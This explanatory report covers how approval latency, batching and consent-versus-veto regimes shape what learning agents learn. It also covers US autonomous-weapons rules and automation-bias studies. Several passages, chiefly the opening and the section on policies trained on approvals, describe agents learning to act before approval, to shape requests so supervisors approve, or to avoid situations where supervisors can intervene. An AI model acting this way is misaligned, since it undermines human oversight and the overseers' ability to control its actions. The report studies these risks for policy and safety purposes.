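# Timing of human authorization and its effect on what autonomous agents learn

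## How an agent learns while a human authorizes its actions

Under human authorization, an autonomous system must get a person's decision before it takes certain actions. Some weapons work this way, as do some cockpit automation and some programs that write code or operate a computer for someone. The decision may take two seconds or two hours, and sometimes it never comes. It may cover one action or twenty. If the system also learns from experience, these details can affect what it learns. It might learn to act before the decision arrives, because waiting lowers its score (preemptive action), or to arrange its requests so that people approve them more readily (choice shaping).

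### States, actions and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Sutton and Barto (2018) define the terms in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. An invented robot will illustrate them.

The robot patrols a warehouse yard at night, and a supervisor in a control room must approve some of its actions. The program that steers the robot is the *agent*. At each step, the agent receives the *state*, a description of where the robot is, how much charge it has left, what the camera shows, and whether a request is pending. The agent then picks an *action*, such as driving on, stopping to watch, or proposing to lock a gate. One step later, it receives a *reward*, a single number. Suppose the owners set the reward at +10 for shutting a gate in front of an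 intruder, −20 for shutting one on an employee, and 0 for everything else. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, which adds up all the later rewards and usually counts the distant ones for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward one step from now, and γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. If the robot rightly locks the gate at once, the reward adds 10 to the return. If it first waits five steps for an answer, the same reward adds 10 × γ⁵, which is about 9.5 when γ is 0.99 and about 5.9 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 1, the wait does not reduce the return.

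An exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates that last case. A maze robot gets +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, and it shows no improvement. Every escape earns the same return however long it takes, so the training doesn't favour speed. Designers often give −1 for every step in the maze instead. Delay lowers the return only if rewards are discounted, each step carries a penalty, or an opportunity passes while the robot waits.

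The effect of waiting on the return also depends on how the designer defines a step. A step can be a fixed interval of real time or any successive stage of deciding and acting. If the robot's software counts a question and its answer as one step, a two-second wait and a two-hour wait affect the return equally, unless the intruder has left in the meantime.

The supervisor, like the gates and the battery, is part of the *environment*, which Sutton and Barto define as everything the agent cannot change at will. Her speed, her habits and the hour at which she gets tired are regularities in how the environment responds, so training can fit a policy to them just as it can to the battery's drain rate. Sutton and Barto also advise designers to reward what they want achieved, not how the agent achieves it. Asking permission is part of the "how", so an agent rewarded for stopping intruders gets no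 credit for asking first. A tendency to ask has to come from something else, such as a lock on the gate motor that only the supervisor can release, or a penalty for acting without permission.

### One request, from proposal to reward

At 02:14:00 the robot's camera picks up a figure near gate 6, and the policy selects "lock gate 6" as its proposal. The software holds the action back and sends a request to the supervisor's screen. The supervisor is busy with another robot until 02:14:40, then studies the picture for five seconds and presses "yes". The gate locks, and the agent receives a reward once the site has identified the figure.

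The *approval latency* in this cycle is 45 seconds, and the *decision time* is 5 seconds. A second supervisor would shorten the latency without changing the decision time, whereas a rule requiring every answer within ten seconds of the request might shorten both.

*Batching* happens after a request is sent and before it appears on the supervisor's screen. Suppose the software holds the gate 6 request until three more arrive, then shows all four with a single button. The first request now has to wait for the last, and if the supervisor still spends five seconds in total, each picture gets just over one second.

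The *default on silence* is what the software does when nobody answers. Eventually it has to lock the gate anyway, keep waiting, or drop the request. Whoever built the system chose one of these, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice.

The yard also changes during the wait. A person who says "yes" at 02:14:45 is relying on a picture from 02:14:00, and the figure may have left since then. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a military example. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers a search for the individual tanks.

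### Consent and veto

Engineers have long graded arrangements for human authorization by how much they leave to the machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) did this for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. For timing, the most important difference between arrangements is what happens when the human doesn't respond. Under *consent*, the agent waits for approval, while under *veto* it acts unless someone objects in time.

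Aviation researchers call these management by consent and management by exception. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent and most often gave control as their reason. Their preferences shifted towards exception when time pressure was high, workload was high or tasks were less critical. These are stated preferences, so they don't show which regime pilots handle better, but they suggest that people give up the right to be asked first when they have the least time to watch.

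Under consent, a slow supervisor lowers the robot's return because gates stay unresolved for longer. Under veto, she loses some of her own control, since an objection that arrives after the deadline can't stop the action. A longer veto window protects her control but causes the same kind of delay as consent.

Writers on weapons use parallel terms. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a *human-in-the-loop* weapon selects targets and delivers force only with a human command. A *human-on-the-loop* weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a *human-out-of-the-loop* weapon needs no human input. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to its human-supervised one. However, Horowitz notes in *Autonomous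 Weapon Systems* (2025) that US policy does not require a human in the loop.

"In the loop" corresponds roughly to consent, and "on the loop" to veto. The Congressional Research Service counts certain "fire and forget" missiles as in-the-loop weapons because an operator picked the target, even though the missile completes the attack by itself. Human Rights Watch treats a weapon with a person on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is limited enough. A console that asks for approval but proceeds after sixty seconds of silence nominally has a person in the loop, though in practice that person only has a veto.

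The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". According to Just Security, which cites a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator in the field still makes the final call on whether to engage. The same hardware could therefore run under either regime, and its users reportedly chose to require consent.

### What the approver catches

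Approval protects people only to the extent that it stops harmful actions. Suppose the patrol robot makes 100 proposals in a month, and investigators later find that 10 were harmful.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good proposals | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Harmful proposals | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The *catch rate*, h, is the share of harmful proposals that the supervisor rejects. Here she rejects 6 out of 10, so h is 0.6, and the other four go ahead. Accuracy can be high even when h is very low. A supervisor who approved everything would be right 90 times in 100 but have a catch rate of 0. Rejecting everything would raise the catch rate to 1 but make the robot useless, so h means little without the share of good proposals that the supervisor rejects, here 9 out of 90.

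The approval log records the supervisor's answers but not which proposals were harmful, so h can't be calculated from the log alone. Someone has to identify the harmful proposals, either by investigating afterwards or by planting some on purpose. Ten harmful cases is also a small sample, since one more catch would have raised h from 0.6 to 0.7.

### Three routes from the supervisor to the policy

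A supervisor's answer can reach the learner as a reward. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes an example from Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses a key to accept the suggestion. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor uses the accepted and rejected suggestions for online reinforcement learning, which trains the model on fresh data from live use. ZenML's summary of the project, *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, reports that the model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a higher acceptance rate. The programmers' answers therefore changed how often the model proposed an edit, which was the aim in this case because unwanted suggestions interrupt people.

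A programmer's failure to respond can also affect the reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source counterpart to Cursor's set-up, in which the editor reports a rejection if the programmer makes other edits or has not pressed the key to accept a suggestion within 10 seconds. A programmer who was still reading or was away gives the model the same mark as one who disliked the suggestion. Training with this time limit should therefore teach the model to favour suggestions that people can accept quickly, which are not always the best ones, though this is an inference from the rule, not a measured effect.

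An *override* changes the agent's action instead of its reward. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) models this formally. Standard theory assumes that the agent executes the action its policy π chooses. The paper replaces this assumption with a selection function, P_A(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a occurs in state s, given the policy and any changes the supervisor makes. Suppose the robot chooses to lock the gate and the supervisor makes it keep watching. The next reward then follows from watching, even though the policy chose locking. Langlois and Everitt call the policy being trained the virtual policy and the behaviour that actually occurs the empirical policy. Some learning algorithms ignore the difference between the two, while others adapt to it, in some cases by avoiding situations where the supervisor can intervene.

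Even if the supervisor approves every request, the wait changes the robot's return by an amount that depends on what the robot can do in the meantime. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a can-collecting robot for which waiting is an action like any other. Waiting brings in fewer cans than searching does, but it doesn't drain the battery. A patrol robot gives up little if it can continue its round while a request is pending, but it gives up the rest of the round if it has to stand at the gate. Whether asking still gives a higher return than not asking then depends on the length of the wait, the discount factor and what happens to a robot that doesn't ask.

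One rejection can affect what the agent learns in all three ways at once, by giving it negative feedback, replacing its action and delaying it by 45 seconds. An observer who sees only the resulting behaviour will have trouble telling which of these effects caused it.

### Training and deployment

The timing of human authorization changes an agent's policy only if the agent trains in an environment that includes the approval step, or if its developers later retrain it on records of that step. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a language model's policy is the model itself, and that training updates its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Once a developer has frozen the weights and released the model, a supervisor's delay cannot alter them. The same policy may still produce different actions after a long wait, because the wait is now part of the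 state.

A fixed policy can still do badly under delay. Suppose the patrol robot trained in a simulator where every answer came instantly. In a real yard, where answers take 45 seconds, it might repeat its request at every step and send the supervisor many duplicates. The robot would not have learned this as a tactic to wear her down, since its training included no delays, but an observer could easily think it had. The opposite mismatch also occurs. Langlois and Everitt mention a supervisor who keeps an autonomous car from driving off the road during training but is absent afterwards, so the car's policy should not learn to rely on being rescued.

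Some systems combine a fixed part with a learning part. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, keep a base policy fixed and add a layer that learns, at each step, whether to *play* (carry out the base policy's proposal) or *ask*. At the same moment, the human chooses to *trust* or *oversee*, and can change the action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. In one test, the base policy's route ran through lava that had appeared only after its training. The added layer learned to ask near the lava, the overseer learned to step in there, and the pair finished the task with no safety violations. Only the layer learned when to ask; the base policy alone would still have walked into the lava. The overseer in this test was also a learning program, so the result is better evidence about the mechanism than about people. Because the agent and the human choose simultaneously, the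 model includes a penalty for asking but no time spent waiting for an answer.

When a company retrains an agent on its deployment logs, deployment becomes part of training. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding agent that learns from user interactions, with a new version about every five hours. At that pace, approval delays in the morning could affect the weights by the afternoon, if the delays show up in the rewards or the logged states. Weapons are supposed to change far more slowly. The Congressional Research Service notes that US rules require a system altered by machine learning to go through testing and evaluation again.

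To show that the timing of authorization affected what an agent learned, an experimenter needs to train at least two copies of the agent, one with quick human answers and one with slow ones, and then test both with the same delay. If a single agent performs worse when answers come late, that shows only that delay hurts its performance.

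## What DoD Directive 3000.09 says about when a human must decide

The Department of Defense sets the main US rules on human authorization of weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive binds the armed services and the commands that fight wars, but it isn't a statute, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026.

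The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, “Autonomy in Weapon Systems”* sorts weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon can do the same, but its operator can step in and stop an engagement.

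An operator must select the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, but the weapon may then track them, rank them and choose when to fire. The operator may also batch the decision by selecting a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of one model. The directive's definition does not limit the size of the group or how long the selection stays valid.

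The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It therefore does not cover an unarmed patrol robot or a program that breaks into enemy computers, however little time the operator has to approve each step. Whether it covers software that recommends targets to people depends on whether the software counts as part of a weapon. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but it counts cuing potential targets to an operator among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon.

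### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that designers build these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A separate clause requires the people who authorize or operate the weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Neither clause specifies when a human must exercise that judgment.

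According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard requires human involvement in broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. On this reading, a commander who decides on Monday to release a weapon over a certain area on Wednesday could already have exercised the required judgment. The Congressional Research Service also cites a 2018 US government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, because the right level of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. Just Security lists the time available to engage among the factors that affect which level is appropriate.

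By the department's own definition, an autonomous weapon needs nothing more from its operator after activation, and the Congressional Research Service states that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told the news outlet NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, which is true only if switching the weapon on counts as being in the loop.

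### The clauses that deal with time

A weapon must complete each engagement within a timeframe and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. The 2012 version had the same rule for time, and the 2023 version added the limit on area.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy a radar within 30 minutes, and after 30 minutes the drone is still searching. It may either stop or request human input, and if nobody answers the request, it must stop. The clause limits how long an approval lasts, but the commander chooses the limit. A commander who intends a six-hour search can authorize all six hours in a single decision. The clause also doesn't regulate how long the commander deliberates before giving approval.

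The 2012 version explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost communications would not select and engage targets no operator had chosen. The 2023 version no longer contains the sentence setting out this requirement. It mentions degraded communications only in its definition of "failure", in a list of causes that includes jamming and software errors.

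The definitions still cover some of what the old rule covered. A drone that picked a new target after losing its link would be functioning as an autonomous weapon, and a design that allowed this would need approval as one. An operator-supervised weapon must also let its operator stop an engagement "in the event of a weapon system failure". Since degraded communications can cause a failure, this seems to require some way of stopping the weapon even when the link is poor. The definition of an autonomous weapon without supervision has no comparable requirement. The Congressional Research Service gives operations without communications as a reason for wanting such weapons.

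Under the directive, most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they protect bases or crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses enough incoming weapons to overwhelm the defence. The 2023 version extends the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons may target only materiel (equipment, not people), and they must still meet the requirements for testing and human judgment.

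The department allows a veto here, rather than requiring consent, because an operator may not have time to approve every interception. In a hypothetical attack, a ship detects 30 missiles 15 kilometres away, all flying towards it at 300 metres a second. They would hit in 50 seconds, so the operator would have less than two seconds to approve each interception.

The directive requires that a supervised weapon allow the operator to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is the closest it comes to setting a minimum decision time. It does not specify a number of seconds or minutes for any category of weapon, or limit how many decisions an operator may face in an hour. The clause on controls and displays, whose stated purpose is to help operators make informed decisions, covers clear instructions, feedback on the system's status, and procedures for switching functions on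 and off.

Senior officials could still reject a weapon because its operators would have too little time. Before fielding, they must verify that the controls, training and doctrine have been shown to allow appropriate judgment, and a three-second window might well fail that test. But this protection depends on the reviewers and doesn't cover weapons that are exempt from review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, although the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

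### Weapons that change after testing

The testing rules matter for learning systems because a weapon can pass its tests with one policy and later run another. After the first round of operational testing, any further changes to a system must undergo appropriate verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. The testing clauses don't mention machine learning or retraining, but "any further changes" is broad enough to include both, and the Congressional Research Service reads the rule that way.

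The directive is less clear about how much testing a retrained weapon needs. It calls for additional tests of each new or revised "operating state", which it defines as a variable or vector reflecting the system's status. Changes to the matrix that describes how the system can move between states may require a new test of the whole system. Retraining might leave a weapon with the same states as before (searching, tracking, waiting for an answer, firing) but make it move from tracking to a request for approval much sooner. The same transitions would be possible, but their frequencies would change. A strict tester would treat this as a revised state, while a lenient one might run only the standard safety checks.

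A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A series of small updates might never reach that threshold, even if together they changed the weapon's behaviour a good deal.

The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new input data. Before fielding, officials must verify that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. The department therefore wants retraining ready as a remedy but also has to test each change, and doing both gets harder as updates come faster.

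### Flexible standard or missing standard

The case for leaving "appropriate" undefined is that weapons vary widely. No single minimum time for human judgment could be both long enough to protect civilians in a planned air strike and short enough to make missile defence possible. Michael Horowitz, who led the update of the directive as a Pentagon official in 2022, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technology. He trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, though he thinks Congress could usefully write the human role in decisions about force into law.

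Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for policy attention to autonomous weapons, accepts that there is a serious case for them, partly because a force that observes, decides and acts faster than its enemy gains an advantage. Small Wars Journal (2026) published a sharper argument that adversaries may not accept the limits the United States adopts, and that restraint may do more harm if it only makes American forces slower and more vulnerable.

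Critics reply that a standard this flexible rules out very little. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Under Human Rights Watch's stricter test of supervision, some weapons that the directive classes as operator-supervised could count as fully autonomous. The objection applies to both early and last-moment decisions. A commander may have exercised judgment hours before the strike, on facts that have since changed, or an operator may have had two seconds to object. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* describes a possible case in which a partly fabricated intelligence assessment leads to a targeting recommendation that someone approves in seconds.

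The defenders are right that one minimum decision time could not fit every weapon, but the department could set a minimum for each class of weapon or type of mission. It already separates missile defence from other uses when deciding which weapons need senior review, and could do the same for decision times. Even then, commanders would lose some targets while waiting, and an operator could let a required 60 seconds pass without examining anything relevant. But the department could at least measure whether its units complied, which is hard to do with a standard of "appropriate" judgment.

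### The attempts to change the rules in 2026

A presidential memorandum of June 5 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days, by early September. The memorandum followed a January instruction from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that AI vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and a public dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. There appears to have been no public report of a new version by early December, but the defence committees in Congress might hear of one first because the department must notify them of any change within 30 days.

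In July, Just Security published a proposal for the rewrite that would keep the existing categories but tighten them. Under the proposal, the Pentagon would clarify how narrowly an operator must define a "specific target group" and what happens to the approval if the group scatters before the weapon arrives. That would address stale approvals more directly than the current text does. The proposal also raises the question of where AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of an operation belong, since the present categories describe single weapons.

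The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence policy law, on June 10 and reported it as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) five days later. As Liang describes the draft, it would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add requirements for operators and systems. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection.

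Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews the same draft section by section. The draft would divide military AI into two risk tiers, set a required level of human judgment for each, and require training in how to question and override a system's output. It would also ban lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, with no waiver. The less detailed House version would instruct the Pentagon to update the directive and extend it to AI systems that recommend or materially influence decisions about force, which would settle whether the directive covers targeting software. Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *HALO Act* (2026), would also cover weapon systems whose AI generates, ranks or recommends targets.

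None of the Senate bills specifies how much time an operator needs. Just Security questions whether operators can exercise independent judgment if they have to validate hundreds of recommendations on a compressed schedule. Two proposals would slow some approvals, however. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review, giving doubtful cases more time than routine ones. In the House, Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill in July that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source other than AI for the first five years. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the bill exempts missile defence. Checking a second source takes time, so the rule would in practice create an unstated minimum review time. Unlike a plain waiting period, it also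 specifies what the person has to do in that time.

The general principle of human control has broad support. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) quotes Vice President Vance as saying that humans must make decisions over life and death. That principle leaves timing largely open, because a decision made six hours ahead and one made in two seconds are both human decisions.

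The House and Senate still had to negotiate a common text, which usually passes in December or January. On October 22 the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust safeguards (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, 2026), so the outcome was open then. Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans to name a commander for its new Autonomous Warfare Command by January 7 and have the command operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

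### Review times in Gaza and Iran

The best-known figure for how long people spend reviewing AI-generated targets comes from Israel, which is not subject to the directive. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, and the check was often to confirm that the target was a man. According to the magazine, the officers knew that the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten.

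The Israeli military denied that it used an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently and verify that it complied with international law and the military's own rules. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since officers under pressure could cut a required independent examination to 20 seconds. The magazine relied on anonymous testimony, while the military only described its procedures. Records of how long each review took would help settle this, but neither side has published any.

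If the check was as the officers described it, the shortage of time was only part of the problem. Confirming that a target is male can catch a woman whom the system marked by mistake, but it cannot catch a wrongly marked man, whether the check lasts 20 seconds or 20 minutes.

Public figures on the 2026 US campaign against Iran show the pace of targeting but not how long reviews took. American forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Just Security describes as ten times what they could process before they had Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting platform. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said in a sworn declaration that over 2,000 munitions were used against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 targets in 40 days of US and Israeli strikes and called the pace nearly unprecedented in modern conflict.

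A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each target may have received much more time than that. Fifty teams working in parallel around the clock could each spend 72 minutes on a target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war began. The tenfold increase is more informative. If the number of reviewers stayed the same and they were already fully occupied, the time per target must have fallen by about nine tenths. The public figures don't include the number of reviewers.

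Maven also changed how requests reach the people who decide. In a demonstration reported by ABC 17 News, the same AI chief, Cameron Stanley, showed the software identifying possible targets and moving them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Staff previously did this across eight or nine separate systems. The old process was slow but may have given people more chances to notice mistakes. Nobody has published a comparison of error rates.

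A strike in the first days of the war hit an elementary school in Minab. Nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error, and reporting over the summer indicated that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If so, reviewing the same file for longer would not have helped unless the reviewer had also checked how old the information was.

At a congressional hearing on September 16, witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control over AI-enabled decisions, and that AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). These are critics' warnings, not measurements, but they concern recommendations, where the directive's coverage is most doubtful, as well as weapons that fire by themselves.

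### A policy trained on approvals

The directive has no clause on what a weapon may learn from the people who approve its actions. It does not forbid a developer from logging every operator's "yes" or "no" and using it as a reward in training, or require anyone to tell the operators. The record-keeping in the Senate draft would make such logs more complete, but the draft has no reported provision on using them for training.

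Some general requirements would still apply. Testing must include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and the department's AI principles call for auditable data sources and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A tester could use these clauses to examine whether a weapon acts differently when approval comes late. But nothing requires the tester to vary the delay, so a weapon that behaved well when answers came after five seconds could pass without being tested with answers after five minutes. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) similarly cautions that the usual evaluations of AI models in military targeting reveal little about how the models behave under time pressure or how people under stress interact with them. It adds that the human feedback used in reinforcement learning varies widely with the people who give it.

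The rules are better suited to catching preemptive action than choice shaping. A semi-autonomous weapon that learned to fire at targets no operator had selected would no longer meet the directive's definition of semi-autonomous, and the strike could count as an "unintended engagement", which designers have to guard against. A weapon that learned which targets to show first, or when in a shift to show them, would still meet the definition, because the operator would select every target and the directive expressly allows a semi-autonomous weapon to cue and prioritize targets by itself. If reviewers spent 20 seconds on each target and checked only one thing, training on their approvals would favour targets that passed that check, but the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous.

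## Time pressure and automation bias in the person who approves

The evidence only partly supports the expectation that an operator with 20 seconds for each target will accept whatever the machine proposes. Researchers have studied this kind of acceptance since at least the early 1990s, and in recent years several teams have tested it on military cadets, officers and soldiers. In some experiments, people with less time relied on the machine more or used its advice less well. In others, the deadline made no measurable difference. In the largest military study, people trusted a human analyst more than the machine.

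### What counts as automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely on AI decision aids more than their reliability justifies. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a classic example from 1992, in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Other cockpit indicators contradicted the checklist, but 75% of the pilots complied. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Because people err without automation too, the difference between the two figures measures the bias better than the 75% alone.

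The pilots acted on a wrong prompt, which is an error of *commission*. In an error of *omission*, someone fails to act because no prompt came, as when the autopilot gives no alert and the pilot misses a drift in altitude. An approver mainly risks errors of commission under consent, where every action begins with a request. Omission matters more under veto, because the approver has to notice a problem unprompted.

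Automation bias also requires contrary evidence that the person could check. Suppose the patrol robot requests approval to lock gate 6 because of an intruder, but a second camera shows that the figure is wearing a staff badge. If the supervisor approves without looking at the second camera, she shows what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias. If she sees the badge and approves anyway, the bias is strong. If the yard has no second camera, her approval is still a mistake, but it isn't automation bias.

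*Complacency* is close to the weak form, but it describes how little someone monitors, whatever they then decide. A supervisor who has stopped checking is complacent even on a night when the robot makes no mistakes. Justified trust can look the same from outside. If the robot is right in 99 cases out of 100 and the supervisor alone would be right in 95, she does well to follow it when she has no other evidence, although she will sometimes approve an error. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing: someone chooses their own judgment over a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

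An operator who never had a reasonable chance to check falls outside the definition of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if operators of Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, had no time to verify a target, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system, not from automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted. The two accounts disagree about how much time operators had, but both shift attention from the operator to the people who set the procedure.

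### Why less time need not mean more approval

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, summarizes earlier research on how people cope with tight deadlines. People work faster, concentrate on the information that seems most important, and ignore some of the rest. They may also stick to one familiar method even if it is a poor one.

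A hurried supervisor does not automatically say "yes". She becomes more dependent on the robot's recommendation if she skips the second camera, but less dependent if she skips the recommendation and looks only at the picture.

A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows how far the outcome depends on habit. Let e be the share of requests that the supervisor properly examines, d the share of harmful proposals she catches among those, and r the share of unexamined requests she rejects. Her catch rate is then

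h = e × d + (1 − e) × r

Suppose the approver examines three quarters of the requests, catches 80% of the harmful ones among them, and approves everything else. Her catch rate, h, is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. If a shorter deadline cuts the share she examines to a quarter, h falls to 0.2. If she then rejects two thirds of the requests she hasn't examined instead of approving them all, h is 0.2 + 0.75 × 2/3, or 0.7. This is higher than before the deadline was shortened, but she also rejects many good requests.

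When an approver doesn't answer a request, the console's default can have the same effect as a habitual answer. Dropping the request works like rejecting it, and proceeding works like approving it.

### Experiments that shortened the deadline

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission by accepting or rejecting automated advice. They had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tatasciore and Loft's participants also caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had less time.

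Tatasciore and Loft also varied the system's transparency. Higher transparency made people more accurate and more trusting, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter time limit. This may be because reading an explanation uses up some of the same 12 seconds. The result is good evidence that hurried people supervise a machine less well, but weaker evidence of automation bias, because hurried people also make more mistakes when they work alone.

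In a luggage-screening experiment reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave participants 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some worked manually, while others had a decision aid of high or low reliability. When the advice came before the person's own inspection, the shorter limit reduced performance whether or not people had an aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter limit reduced performance only for people without an aid.

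The order of events therefore made a difference that the aid alone did not. A person who has already looked at the image can compare the advice with what they saw. In both experiments, though, the human and the machine together mostly did worse than the machine alone would have. The participants must have overruled good advice, or undone its benefit in some other way, more than they corrected bad advice.

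Boussemart and colleagues studied a planning task with longer time limits. They recruited 18 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and analysed data from 16. Participants matched missiles to missions by hand or with an automated tool. They had five minutes in the calmer scenario. In the other, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, which left a minute and a half to make a new plan.

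Time pressure doubled the odds of using the tool more (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). With so few participants, the true effect could be slight or more than threefold. Neither overall performance nor the sequences of steps people used to solve the problem changed significantly. The new orders gave people a different problem as well as less time.

Using this tool more was not necessarily a mistake, because its plans always met the hard constraints, such as the right warhead for the mission. They were seldom the best possible plans, though. The participant who scored highest under pressure trusted the tool, accepted its plan and then reassigned two missiles. Some others refused to use an unfamiliar algorithm because they thought they could do better by hand. Several said afterwards that they should have turned to the tool when the orders changed, but had felt too much pressure to think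 clearly. The deadline may have made them rely less on automation.

### Drone operators with four seconds to decide

Salatino and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants acted as drone operators and had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack. In some blocks, an AI recommendation appeared after the participant had reviewed the details. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly ruled out in others. In the "moral" scenarios, attacking would put civilians or infrastructure at risk, while holding back could lead to allied deaths.

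Participants attacked in 95.8% of the clear attack scenarios, 1.8% of the clear no-attack scenarios and 60.3% of the moral ones. Salatino and colleagues report that the type of scenario affected these decisions. They report no such effect for any other factor, including the time limit and the AI.

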